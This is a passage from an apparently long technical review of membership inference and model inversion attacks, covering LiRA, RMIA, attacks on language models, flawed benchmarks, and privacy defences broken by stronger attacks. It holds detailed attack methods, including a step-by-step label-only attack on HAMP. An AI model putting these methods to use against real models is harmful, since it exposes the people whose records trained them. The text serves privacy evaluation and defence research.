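1. Pick k directions at random and give the population a huge variance along them and a variance of 1 along all others. Make k larger than m, the number of reference records.
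2. Help the attacker by revealing which part of each reference record lies along the secret directions. The attacker now knows m secret directions and m ordinary ones, but has learned nothing about where the others are.
3. Show that the directions the attacker knows add at most 2√(m / (n + n²ρ²)) to the advantage, which is tiny if m is far below n + n²ρ². What remains is the same game with k − m secret directions and no reference records.
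4. Show that without reference records, all directions look alike to the attacker. The only useful facts are the length of the target record, the length of the release, and the inner product of the two.
5. Show that the remaining secret directions add so much random variation that these three numbers look almost the same for members and non-members.
6. Conclude that the attacker's advantage, averaged over all choices of the secret directions, is below 0.02. For every attack with too few reference records, there is therefore at least one population on which it fails.

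### Two ways to use knowledge of the population

Haghifam and colleagues connect the theorem to practice by distinguishing two forms of attack. Let ψ be the statistic the attacker computes and τ the threshold it must exceed. A test of the general form flags a record when

ψ(record, output, population) ≥ τ(record, population),

and a test of the restricted form flags it when

ψ(record, output) ≥ τ(record, population).

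Most attacks in use have the restricted form. The statistic is typically the model's loss on the record, which requires no knowledge of the population, and the attacker uses population data only to train the shadow models that set the threshold. For a fixed FPR such as 5%, a constant number of shadow models, each trained on n records, sets the threshold about as well as perfect knowledge of the population would. Attackers often train these models on overlapping samples, which reduces the total data needed to about 2n records.

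A restricted test therefore gains almost nothing from more than about n reference records. The theorem describes cases where about n records are too few but many more are enough, so a general test can succeed where restricted tests fail, however well they set their thresholds. Adding more loss-based attacks to a suite would not fix this.

Restricted tests are the best possible under conditions that Sablayrolles and colleagues derived, but ordinary neural network training does not meet those conditions. Haghifam and colleagues point to an existing attack that learns its test by quantile regression and could in principle use more data, although its published experiments used only about n reference records.

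Whether an attacker could get 100 times as much data as a model was trained on depends on the model. Someone with a million similar records from a national database could attack a hospital's model trained on 10,000 patients. But nobody has 100 times as much comparable data for a language model trained on much of the public web.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about averages and does not supply a stronger attack on neural networks. Averages are still relevant to neural networks because, as Azize and Basu point out, each step of DP-SGD releases a noisy average of clipped gradients. But a network with a million weights has a gradient covariance matrix with a trillion entries, so the attack that estimates the whole matrix would be impractical.

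The result also concerns a family of cases built to be hard. Each case pairs a population with its own algorithm, which adds noise in the shape of that population's covariance. Any given attack with few reference records must fail on some of these pairs, but it may work well on real data with simpler structure. Haghifam and colleagues leave open whether a single algorithm could be this hard for every attacker with limited data.

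The constants are also very loose, and Haghifam and colleagues did not try to improve them. The proof with explicit constants requires n + n²ρ² to be at least 10¹⁹, and it shows that the attacker fails with up to 6 × 10⁻⁶ (n + n²ρ²) reference records. At ρ = 0.1, the training set must have at least about 32 billion records. At that size, the attacker fails even with 60 trillion reference records, about 1,900 times the training set. The proof therefore doesn't establish the figure of a million reference records for a training set of 10,000, which only illustrates how the requirement grows.

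People who prefer realistic attack tests can also cite the theorem. In the hard cases, attackers with only a modest amount of reference data provably can't achieve an advantage above 0.02, so a bound for a fully informed attacker greatly overstates the threat from them. But an evaluator usually can't measure how much real attackers know about the population.

### Whether newer attacks close the gap

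None of the newer attacks closes the gap for neural networks in general, although some use information that loss-based attacks ignore.

A few attacks already have the general form. *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (2023) describes one that estimates the mean and inverse covariance of the gradients from background data, uses them to test each training step, and adds up the evidence. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (Michel, Basu and Kaufmann, 2026) applies a similar score to successive releases of a model, comparing the change in the weights with the target's gradient and weighting the comparison by the inverse gradient covariance. On a simple classifier of clothing images, this attack detected more leakage than two loss-based attacks on the same pair of releases. The attacker must know when the target may have entered the training data and have the models from just before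 and just after, so someone who downloads only the finished model cannot use this attack.

Other attacks use the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply it rises as the weights move away from their trained values. *Membership Inference Attack Using Self Influence Functions* (Cohen and Giryes, 2022) estimates how much a record influences the model's loss on that same record. The inverse Hessian attack from Suri and colleagues estimates how strongly a record pulled on the weights and whether it pulled in the same direction as the rest of the training data. On a small network trained on 80,000 purchase records, it found 13.7% of members at an FPR of 1% and 7.5% at an FPR of 0.1%. LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues, found 4.7% and 1.0%. LiRA did slightly better on one of the two image datasets tested.

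The two attacks also catch different records. Suri and colleagues tested both on 500 members from a smaller version of the purchase data, with an FPR of about 5% for each attack. Their reported agreement rates imply that LiRA found 110 members and the curvature attack found 115, with only 42 found by both. A suite containing only one of the attacks would miss most of the members the other finds.

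However, the inverse Hessian attack needs every training record except the target and performs much worse without them, so it is more practical for a developer testing its own model than for an outsider. Haghifam and colleagues call curvature attacks promising but note that they would not do well on the problem in the theorem. An average minimises a loss whose curvature is the same for any data, so the curvature reveals nothing about the population's covariance.

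An attack described as "Bayes-optimal" may only approximate the optimal attack. In *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*, Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025) start from the probability that a record was in the training set, given the model. Computing it exactly would require averaging over every possible combination of other records in the training set and over the models that training on each combination could produce, so they approximate it with one set of shadow models reused for all targets. Their attack, BASE, matches or beats LiRA and a newer attack called RMIA with less computation. They also prove that BASE and RMIA are equivalent at one setting of RMIA.

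For ordinary data, BASE compares the model's loss on a record with a baseline from the shadow models, so it has the restricted form. Its optimality depends on the assumptions that make the loss sufficient. When several loss-based attacks converge on the same score, they may have extracted nearly all the information in the loss, but the weights could still contain more. The same theory produced a clear gain for graph neural networks, which learn from linked records. Adding a record to their training data also changes the losses of its neighbours, and an attack that accounts for this did much better than earlier ones.

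For averages, theory comes much closer to closing this gap. Gaucher and colleagues present a robust attack, meaning one that works against every sufficiently accurate algorithm, however it adds noise. The attacker knows the true mean and flags records that point in the same direction as the release's error. If there are more features (d) than records (n) and the typical error per feature is well below √d/n, the attack very probably identifies at least one member, with an FPR of at most 1/(2n). With 10,000 records and a million features, that threshold is 0.1 standard deviations.

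The attack works because the algorithm has no access to the true mean either, so it can't keep its errors out of the direction that reveals members. Gaucher and colleagues also note that a differentially private algorithm with ε = 0.1 can reach an error of about √d/n while preventing any attack this accurate. The best attack and the best guarantee therefore nearly match, but only for an attacker who knows the population. An attacker who doesn't know the covariance may still need the theorem's n + n²ρ² reference records.

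## Experiments on how strong membership inference attacks are, 2017 to 2026

Theory gives reason to expect stronger attacks on neural networks, but it does not provide them. The practical evidence comes from experiments in which researchers attacked the same kinds of model with successively better methods. None of these models had a special privacy defence.

### The first attacks on neural networks

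Reza Shokri and colleagues brought membership inference to machine learning in 2017. The attacker trains shadow models on data similar to the target model's training data and collects the shadow models' outputs on records they did and did not train on. The attacker then trains another neural network to tell the two kinds of output apart and applies it to the target model. Yeom and colleagues' loss threshold, the low-loss rule from the first section, dates from the same period and needs no extra models.

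When Carlini and colleagues re-ran the shadow-model attack in 2021, it was about as accurate on CIFAR-10 as the loss threshold. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the loss threshold found no members and the shadow-model attack found 0.3%, little better than the 0.1% expected from blind guessing. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes, the loss threshold found 0.0% of members and the shadow-model attack found 1.6%. Both attacks are now obsolete as tests of privacy, although the loss threshold is still used as a baseline.

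Sablayrolles and colleagues had published a stronger attack in 2019. It compared a record's loss with a threshold specific to that record, halfway between its average losses on shadow models trained with and without it. The attack was right only 56.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, less often than an attack that used one loss threshold for all records, but it found 1.7% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. Two attacks from 2021 found 0.1% or fewer at the same FPR, though they would have ranked higher by average accuracy.

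### How LiRA works

LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues introduced in the same paper, also judges each record by its own standard. It has six steps:

1. Train many reference models on random halves of a pool of data like the target's, so that each record is in the training data of half the models. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 for CIFAR-10.
2. Run the record through every reference model and note the probability p that each gives to the correct label.
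3. Turn each p into a score, log(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, while these scores roughly follow a bell curve.
4. Fit one Gaussian to the scores from models that trained on the record and another to the scores from models that did not.
5. Compute the score of the model under attack on the record, and divide the height of the first curve at that score by the height of the second.
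6. Flag the record if the ratio is above a threshold, which sets the FPR.

LiRA's ratio estimates P divided by Q in the Neyman–Pearson test, but it uses a single number per query instead of everything the attacker can see.

An invented example shows why the ratio helps. Suppose the model under attack gives the correct label a probability of 99.6% for an odd photograph, which is a score of 5.5, and 99.95% for an ordinary one, which is a score of 7.6. For the odd photograph, reference models that trained on it have an average score of 6 with a standard deviation of 1, and those that didn't have an average of 2 with a standard deviation of 2, so the ratio at 5.5 is about 8. For the ordinary photograph, the averages are 7 and 6.8, both with a standard deviation of 1, so the ratio at 7.6 is only about 1.15. A loss threshold would rank the ordinary photograph as the likelier member because its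 loss is lower, but LiRA ranks the odd one as likelier.

Real networks follow this pattern. Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* that the members with the highest LiRA scores have a low loss on the model under attack but a high loss on models that never saw them. A plain loss threshold can't distinguish these members from records that have a low loss even without being trained on.

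On CIFAR-10, LiRA identified 8.4% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, while the best of eight earlier attacks, which concentrates on outliers, identified 2.2%. At an FPR of 0.001%, LiRA identified 2.2% and none of the earlier attacks identified more than 0.1%. The loss threshold had identified no members on the same models, so a score of zero from one attack did not rule out a leak that another could exploit. Average accuracy rose only from 60.3% for the best earlier attack to 63.8% for LiRA.

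The improvement was much smaller for text. On a small language model trained for 20 passes over WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, LiRA found 1.4% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with 1.1% for the best earlier attack.

LiRA's main disadvantage is the amount of computation it needs. A CIFAR-10 model took Carlini and colleagues six minutes to train, so training 256 of them takes about a day, though the same models can be reused for every record. But an attacker who later learns of a new target record must train new models that include it. An offline version of the attack needs no such models, because it measures only how unusual the score would be for a model that had not seen the record. At an FPR of 0.1%, its TPR was at most 20% lower than that of the full attack with the same number of models.

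### RMIA and later attacks on image classifiers

Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, designed an attack called RMIA for people who can afford only a few reference models. It compares the target record with many random records from the population. For each record, the attacker divides the probability that the model under attack gives to the correct label by the average probability from the reference models. Call this quotient r. It is high when the model fits a record better than models of its kind usually do. The attack's score is

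score(x) = the share of population records z for which r(x) / r(z) ≥ γ,

where γ is a constant of at least 1. The attacker flags x if the score is high enough. If r is 1.2 for the target but also around 1.2 for most other records, the model is merely better than the reference models all round, and the target gets a low score when γ is above 1. RMIA needs only an average from the reference models, while LiRA also needs a variance, which is hard to estimate from a handful of models.

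With four reference models on CIFAR-10, RMIA found 2.9% of members at a false positive rate of 0.01%, and LiRA found 1.4%. With 254 reference models, RMIA found 4.3% and LiRA found 3.4%, a gap about as large as the variation between the models under attack.

RMIA's lead with few models is well established, but its lead with many is disputed. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (2025) found LiRA slightly ahead of RMIA on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 0.1%, and far ahead on CIFAR-100, with a TPR of 50.2% against 39.7%. The paper's new attack reached 54.6%. Over four image datasets, it improved on the best earlier attack by 4% to 31% in relative terms.

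The table gives the TPR of each attack and of the attack it improved on. These rates are comparable only within a row, because each team trained its own models.

| Newer attack | Compared with | FPR | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shokri's shadow models (2017) | Loss threshold | 0.1% | 0.0% → 0.3% | 0.0% → 1.6% |
| LiRA (2021) | Best of eight earlier attacks | 0.1% | 2.2% → 8.4% | 7.4% → 27.6% |
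| RMIA (2023), 4 reference models | LiRA | 0.01% | 1.4% → 2.9% | 3.6% → 7.1% |
| RMIA (2023), 254 reference models | LiRA | 0.01% | 3.4% → 4.3% | 10.9% → 11.4% |
| Imitative attack (2025) | LiRA | 0.1% | 11.1% → 13.9% | 50.2% → 54.6% |

LiRA identified 27.6% of CIFAR-100 members in one team's experiment and 50.2% in another's. The way a model was trained can therefore affect the score more than the choice among recent attacks.

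### Language models

Training reference models for a large language model means training more large language models, so most researchers have used attacks that need less compute. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five of them on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on the Pile, a public collection of text. One attack was the loss threshold. The other four adjusted the loss using the loss of a single ready-made model, how well the text compresses, the loss on slightly altered copies of the text, or only the least predictable words.

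The main reported measure was AUC, the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. Like advantage, AUC averages over everyone, so it can hide a few exposed records. On the 12-billion-parameter model, the five attacks had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.56 over the whole Pile. GitHub code was the only part on which any of them exceeded 0.6.

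Duan and colleagues identified two causes. First, the models are trained on an enormous amount of text, usually seen only once, so no single document has much effect. The attacks worked better on other models trained for more passes over the same data. Second, non-member texts overlap with the training data, which blurs the distinction between members and non-members. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word runs in the non-member Wikipedia texts also appeared somewhere in the training data, as did 76.9% of those in the non-member GitHub files.

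These results could mean that pre-trained language models leak little, or that the attacks were weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried to find out by running LiRA in full. They trained more than 4,000 reference models in the style of GPT-2, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each on up to 50 million examples from C4, a public collection of web text. They chose LiRA over RMIA because it did better in this setting, and used 128 reference models per attack because doubling the number improved AUC by only 0.2%.

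The models were trained realistically, with one pass over about 20 tokens (words or word pieces) of text per parameter. LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.592 for the smallest model, 0.699 for the one with 85 million parameters, and 0.553 for the largest.

Attack AUC rose above 0.7 when the researchers departed from normal practice. On a model with 44 million parameters, it was 0.620 after one pass over the training text and 0.744 when they trained for two passes over half as much text. Training a model with 140 million parameters for ten passes raised attack AUC from 0.573 to 0.797.

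Hayes and colleagues therefore disproved the idea that membership inference fails on pre-trained language models. But they did not attack the models that Duan and colleagues had used, and nobody has published a LiRA score for a 12-billion-parameter Pythia. On their largest model, LiRA with 128 reference models trained for the attack scored no higher than the 0.558 that Duan and colleagues got with one existing reference model on a model 12 times as large. LiRA therefore made a large difference at some model sizes but perhaps little at others.

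The accusations were also unreliable. In a pool where half the records were members, 713 of the 1,000 records with the highest LiRA scores on the 140-million-parameter model were members. If only one record in ten had been a member, the same error rates would make about 22% of those accusations correct. LiRA's success, sometimes taken as a warning of worse attacks, did not mean that training text was easy to extract. The researchers estimated that extracting even the easiest of the 713 members with 90% probability would take more than 230,000 attempts.

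Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what weaker, more feasible attacks could achieve. This is a reasonable guide for attacks that use the model's loss, but nobody has proved the bound. LiRA uses only the model's loss on the record, so the results don't show what attackers who can read the weights could achieve.

Dodd and colleagues suggest that the signal is weaker in language models because web text contains many near-copies. A model's behaviour on one passage is largely fixed by similar passages elsewhere, so including the passage itself changes little. Training an image classifier on an image makes its output on that image much less variable, which LiRA exploits. In a language model, the variance hardly changes, and the attacker can use only a small shift in the average.

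### Scores inflated by flawed evaluation data

Some attacks on language models appeared to work far better than this, with AUCs around 0.8. The evaluators usually used old documents as members and documents written after the model's training as non-members. An attack can then succeed by recognising the age of the text, much as attackers did in Humphries and colleagues' experiment by recognising the population.

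*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in the WikiMIA benchmark, which uses Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. Debeshee Das and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in these articles, with no access to any language model. It had a TPR of 94.7% at an FPR of 5%, far better than the best attack proposed on that benchmark. Cleaning the data by removing non-members that overlap with the training data can introduce a similar flaw, because the remaining non-members are unusual texts. A word-counting classifier reached an AUC of up to 0.86 on some data filtered this way.

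Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by using a saved copy of a model from partway through its training. The developers had shuffled the text beforehand, so the documents already used for training and those not yet used came from the same distribution. Classifiers given only the text scored at chance. Six published attacks on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters also scored at chance, with AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513.

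The standard error was about 0.013, so the test could not have distinguished an AUC of 0.52 from guessing. Wang and colleagues also lacked the compute to run the attack that Hayes and colleagues had used. They ran six attacks that need little compute, so the result doesn't show how well a strong attack would do on the same data.

A second benchmark, *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), gave higher scores. It tested 18 attacks on the OLMo 2 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters and fully public training data. The researchers matched members and non-members on quality, date and vocabulary, and checked that a word-counting classifier scored 0.50 on average. The best attacks had an average AUC of 0.68. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs moved by as much as 0.42.

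The average of 0.68 combines very different kinds of text. The attack that compares a text's loss with its compressed size scored 0.59 on ordinary pre-training text but 0.78 on data from a later training stage, which included curated mathematics problems. The benchmark's filter may also partly explain why its scores are higher than the chance-level scores on Pythia. Shi and colleagues kept only non-members that shared less than 20% of their 13-token runs with the training data, and Duan and colleagues had found that non-members with little overlap are easier to distinguish from members.

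That compression attack, from 2021, is one of the simplest in the benchmark, yet none of the other 14 attacks that work without labelled examples did better. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) gave a language model the first half of a training passage, generated 20 possible second halves and used membership scores to choose the true one. Similarly, most of the newer scores did about as well as choosing the most probable text, and some did worse.

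Researchers are still developing attacks that need less compute. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) proposes one that needs no reference models, but still describes LiRA as the "gold standard" for high-precision inference. According to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026), the compute needed for retraining remains the main obstacle to routine use of LiRA and similar attacks.

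### LiRA under realistic assumptions

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) present the strongest challenge to LiRA's reputation in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*. Their experiment gave the attacker 256 reference models and data from the right distribution, but changed three other features of earlier tests.

Their first change was to the models under attack. Earlier CIFAR-10 models were right almost as often on new images as on training images, which made them look well trained, but they were far too confident about the training images. In the researchers' copy of the usual set-up, the average loss was 71 times higher on test images than on training images. Standard techniques against overfitting, such as more varied image distortions and randomly switching off parts of the network during training, reduced this ratio to 1.9. Starting from a model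 already trained on a larger image collection reduced it to 1.4. Neither change cost any accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| CIFAR-10 model | Test accuracy | LiRA's TPR at FPR 0.1% | LiRA's TPR at FPR 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual set-up | 93.6% | 10.3% | 3.96% |
| With techniques against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% | 0.25% |
| The same, starting from a pre-trained model | 97.0% | 0.5% | 0.07% |

The results on CIFAR-100 were similar. LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% fell from 15.8% to 3.1% and then 2.4%. On a dataset of traffic signs, where even the usual set-up produced almost no overconfidence, the TPR started at only 0.3%.

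Jebreel and colleagues also set LiRA's threshold from the reference models. In most published tests, the evaluator chooses it by looking at the scores of the model's real members and non-members, which an outsider can't do. Finally, Jebreel and colleagues assumed that 10% or 1% of the candidates were members, instead of the usual half.

LiRA remained dangerous for the overconfident CIFAR-10 model. At a nominal FPR of 0.001%, 99% of its positive predictions were correct when one candidate in ten was a member, and 95% were correct when one in a hundred was. The figures were 91% and 67% for the model trained with techniques against overfitting, and 71% and 49% for the one that started from a pre-trained model. These last four figures are below the 95% standard for a reliable attack in the critical review by Jebreel and colleagues.

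The researchers also checked whether repeated runs of LiRA flag the same records. At very low FPRs, the flagged records varied greatly between runs because of randomness in model training. The ranking of records from most to least exposed was more stable. An evaluator can use LiRA to find which kinds of records need protection, but a single run is poor evidence about any one person.

This experiment shows that developers can greatly reduce the success of known attacks with techniques they should use anyway, and that earlier headline figures do not apply to well-trained models. This is reassuring for anyone mainly worried about an outsider using today's methods.

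A lower LiRA score is weaker evidence about the worst case. Techniques against overfitting shrink the gap in loss between members and non-members, which is the signal LiRA uses, so the score does not measure how much other information remains in the weights. The result also depended on the version of LiRA. When one in ten candidate records was a member, 91% of accusations against the CIFAR-10 model trained with these techniques were correct if the attacker estimated a separate variance for each record, and 97% were correct if the attacker used one shared variance for all records. The shared-variance version meets the 95% standard, although it found only 0.6% of members.

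Jebreel and colleagues describe their attacker as a conservative upper bound on what a strong outsider could achieve. A stronger attack may still exist, for the same reason as in the language model experiments.

### The size of the next gain

Better attacks have raised the measured leakage of undefended models on several occasions, and in at least one case LiRA found substantial leakage where the previous score was zero. Some current scores are therefore probably too low.

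Past results are much less useful for predicting how much attacks will improve. LiRA multiplied the best earlier TPR by nearly four on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but by only 1.3 on WikiText. Later attacks improved on a well-resourced LiRA by about 5% to 30% on the same CIFAR datasets. These smaller gains could mean that attacks are approaching the supremum for those models, or only that they already use most of the information in the loss. TPR scores alone can't distinguish these explanations, so an evaluator can't soundly estimate the worst case by multiplying a suite's score by a typical past gain.

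## Experiments in which defences passed one set of attacks and failed another

A low attack score is harder to interpret when a model has a privacy defence, because the defence's designers usually know which attacks evaluators will run. Several teams have therefore taken defences that scored well against one set of attacks and tested them against another.

### Two defences that scored close to guessing

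Liwei Song and Prateek Mittal, in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, re-tested two defences whose developers had reported attack accuracy close to 50%, the level of blind guessing. Adversarial regularization trains the model alongside an attacker network. At each step, the attacker learns to tell members of the training set from non-members, and the model then learns to predict well while misleading the attacker. MemGuard adds noise to the model's confidence scores after training, chosen so that an attack network can't tell members from non-members. The noise never changes which label the model ranks first.

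The original evaluations of both defences relied on neural networks trained to recognise members. Song and Mittal used the simple rules from their suite, usually with a separate threshold for each class. The table gives the attack accuracy when half the candidates are members.

| Defence | Data | Reported by the developers | Rule: flag the record if the model labels it correctly | Best of the simple rules |
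|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial regularization | Shopping records | 51.6% | 58.1% | 59.5% |
| Adversarial regularization | Texas hospital records | 51.0% | 55.1% | 58.6% |
| MemGuard | Location check-ins | 50.1% | 68.7% | 69.1% |
| MemGuard | Texas hospital records | 50.3% | 74.2% | 74.2% |

Even the crudest rule, which looks only at whether the model is right, beat the reported figure in all four cases. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, call this rule the gap attack, because its accuracy follows from the gap between the model's accuracy on training data and on new data:

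attack accuracy = 1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2.

The hospital model that MemGuard protected correctly classified 99.95% of its training records and 51.77% of new ones, so the gap attack's accuracy had to be about 74%. MemGuard can't lower that accuracy because it leaves every predicted label unchanged. The two classification figures were enough to show that an attack accuracy of 50.3% was far below what an attacker could achieve.

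MemGuard's developers tested it against six attack networks. Four did not account for the defence, and the other two allowed for noise in the outputs but not for the specific way MemGuard computed it. Song and Mittal argue that defences should be tested against attackers who adapt to them. An attacker who knows the defence can apply it to shadow models and use their outputs to set the attack thresholds.

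Both defences provided some protection. MemGuard lowered the best attack's accuracy by 12 percentage points on the location data and by 5 on the hospital data. On the shopping data, adversarial regularization lowered the best attack's accuracy from about 67% to 59%, but it also lowered the model's test accuracy from 80.9% to 76.6%. Song and Mittal got the same protection by stopping ordinary training early, when the undefended model was about as accurate as the defended one. The best attack on that model was right 59.2% of the time.

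### Five defences and a stronger test

Aerni and colleagues ran a broader test in 2024. They rebuilt five defences on CIFAR-10 and tuned them for privacy while keeping test accuracy at 88% or higher:

- HAMP hides the model's confidence.
- RelaxLoss keeps the training loss from falling below a set level.
- SELENA trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data. The released model then learns, for each record, to imitate only the models that did not train on it.
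- Data-free distillation trains the released model on synthetic images, with labels from a private model that saw the real ones.
- Self-supervised learning trains most of the network on images without labels. It is not a privacy defence by design, but it departs from the kind of training that standard attacks expect. The researchers tested two versions, SimCLR and MoCo.

The table compares an ordinary LiRA evaluation with the researchers' own. Both columns give the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

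| Method | LiRA on ordinary records | New evaluation | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88.0% |
| RelaxLoss | 2.2% | 74.1% | 88.6% |
| SELENA | 6.8% | 52.7% | 92.9% |
| Self-supervised (SimCLR) | 5.8% | 40.6% | 88.1% |
| Self-supervised (MoCo) | 2.0% | 65.0% | 88.4% |
| Data-free distillation | 1.3% | 72.2% | 91.8% |
| DP-SGD, tuned to 88% accuracy | 0.7% | 2.7% | 88.3% |
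| DP-SGD, tuned to 91% accuracy | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91.1% |
| No defence | 13.4% | 100.0% | 94.1% |

The ordinary evaluation understated the leakage of the five defences by factors of 7 to 55. It also ranked them wrongly, giving data-free distillation the lowest leakage score, while the new evaluation gave it the second-highest of the defences. Aerni and colleagues attribute such errors to three common mistakes: averaging over records, using weak or unadapted attacks, and comparing a defence with a weak DP baseline.

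Averaging an attack's success over all records can hide how exposed some of them are. The researchers used 20,000 undefended CIFAR-10 models to measure LiRA's success separately for every image. The TPR was about 4% over all images together but 99.9% for the most exposed image. Training 20,000 models for each defence is impractical, so they used canaries, which are records planted in the training data to test whether an attacker can detect them. They trained 64 models, put each of 500 canaries in the training data of a random half, and scored the attack only on the canaries. Each canary was therefore a non-member for 32 models. This gives 16,000 guesses about non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to 16 false accusations.

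The measured TPR depends heavily on the choice of canaries. On the undefended models, the 500 most exposed real images gave a TPR of 63%, far below that of the single most exposed image, while images with deliberately wrong labels came close to that image's TPR. A model can confidently predict a wrong label only if it memorised that label, so its prediction on such an image is strong evidence of membership.

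LiRA is poorly adapted to self-supervised networks because it relies on the loss on a record's label, and these networks learn mostly without labels. Aerni and colleagues instead measured the similarity between the network's internal representations of two distorted copies of an image, since training pushes these representations together. On ordinary images, this raised the TPR against the MoCo version from 2.0% to 23.6% when the attacker could query the network's internal encoder directly, and to 3.6% when the attacker saw only the final outputs. Mislabelled images were poor canaries because the encoder does not use labels, and photographs from a different collection worked much better.

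**Weak baselines.** Developers often compare a new defence with DP-SGD at a moderate ε, where the noise makes the model much less accurate. None of the five evaluations that Aerni and colleagues examined had used a DP-SGD model with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Since the five defences have no proved bound, the researchers did not require a meaningful bound from DP-SGD either, and reduced its noise until its accuracy was competitive. They built two such baselines, with a proved ε above 3,000 for the first and above 100 million for the second. Both values are too large to rule out a perfect attack. In the tests, however, HAMP, one of the five defences, leaked ten times as much as the first baseline at about the same accuracy.

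DP-SGD lost this advantage when the researchers raised its accuracy to 91.8%, which increased its TPR on canaries to 63.2%. SELENA was more accurate and had a lower TPR of 52.7%, though that is still very poor protection.

For RelaxLoss, SELENA and data-free distillation, Aerni and colleagues used LiRA in both columns, so the whole increase, from 1.3% to 72.2% for data-free distillation, came from measuring the most exposed records. An evaluator can do this with the attack already in use, and a better list of attacks would not have made up for leaving it out. These three cases support taking the worst case over records, but they provide little evidence about the worst case over attacks.

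SELENA's developers proved only that its ensemble of models reveals nothing about a record's membership to someone who queries it on that record alone. But the released model learns from the ensemble's answers on all training records. If a mislabelled photograph has a near-copy in the training data, models that trained on the mislabelled version can pass on its wrong label when they answer for the copy. Mislabelled canaries alone gave a TPR of 13.8%. The TPR rose to 52.7% when a copy of the image was also in the training data half the time, and to 99.7% when the copy was always there. The developers had thought such pairs unlikely in practice, but Aerni and colleagues found several images in CIFAR-10 with near-copies that had different labels.

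### HAMP and an attack that uses only labels

HAMP, as Modi and colleagues describe it, has two parts. During training, the model's target for the correct class is below 100% confidence, with the remainder spread evenly over the other classes, and the loss rewards uncertain predictions. When someone queries the finished model, HAMP also runs it on random noise and replaces the real confidence values with the values from the noise, arranged so that the classes keep their original ranking.

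LiRA uses the confidence in the correct label, so it found only 2.1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Choquette-Choo and colleagues had already broken MemGuard and adversarial regularization with attacks that ignore confidence. They call this kind of defence confidence masking. Any service that returns confidence scores also returns a label, so the defence's threat model always includes attackers who use only labels.

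Labels can reveal confidence to an attacker who asks many questions. In a simple linear classifier with two classes, if p is the model's confidence in one class and w is its list of weights,

distance from the decision boundary = log(p / (1 − p)) / length of w.

In a linear model, a record's distance from the decision boundary gives the model's confidence, up to a constant. An attacker who sees only labels can estimate that distance by altering the record a little at a time until the label flips. Neural networks are not linear, but Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that the approach also works on them, because the predicted labels of training records tend to survive more distortion than those of other records. On data other than images, label-only attacks that used 10,000 queries came within four percentage points of the accuracy of attacks that used confidence scores.

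Aerni and colleagues used a much cheaper version against HAMP:

1. Make 18 versions of the target image, by taking the original and its mirror image and shifting each by −4, 0 or +4 pixels along each axis.
2. Query the model on all 18, and write down 1 if the predicted label matches the record's label and 0 if it does not.
3. Do the same with shadow models that also use HAMP, for which the attacker knows who the members are.
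4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts membership from the 18 digits, and apply it to the model under attack.

Suppose the dataset contains a photograph of a frog labelled "truck". A model that memorised the error might answer "truck" for 15 of the 18 versions, while a model that never saw the photograph would answer "frog" every time. HAMP scrambles all the confidence values but does not change these answers.

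On ordinary images, this attack nearly tripled LiRA's TPR against HAMP. On mislabelled canaries it reached 28.5%, more than ten percentage points above LiRA. In 2026, Modi and colleagues reimplemented HAMP and the attack, again with 64 shadow models and 500 mislabelled canaries, and got the same TPR of 28.5% at an FPR of 0.1%. Their result makes a coding error in the original unlikely, but they used the same design, so it doesn't show how HAMP would do on other kinds of data. They also used the attack on their own defence, which removes suspicious records during training, and it found 0.95% of the canaries.

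The 28.5% figure is too low for attackers who have the model's weights. HAMP scrambles the values only after the model has computed them, so these attackers can switch the scrambling off. When Aerni and colleagues did this and attacked the underlying model with LiRA, they found more than twice as many canaries. For an attacker who can only send queries, the supremum is at least 28.5%, but its exact value is unknown.

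### Rankings that depend on an attack's settings

In model inversion, unlike membership inference, the attacker tries to reconstruct recognisable examples of a class in the training data, such as the face of a person a face classifier can identify. The attacker has the model's weights and an image generator, and adjusts the generator's input until the classifier identifies the generated face as the target person with high confidence. Evaluators then use a separate classifier to check whether the face belongs to that person.

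Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, suspected that developers had fitted their defences to one standard attack with its published settings. They kept the trained models and the generator fixed, but changed the attack's loss function and raised its learning rate tenfold. The table gives the share of reconstructions that the separate classifier assigned to the right person, for some of the 13 models they tested on a collection of face photographs.

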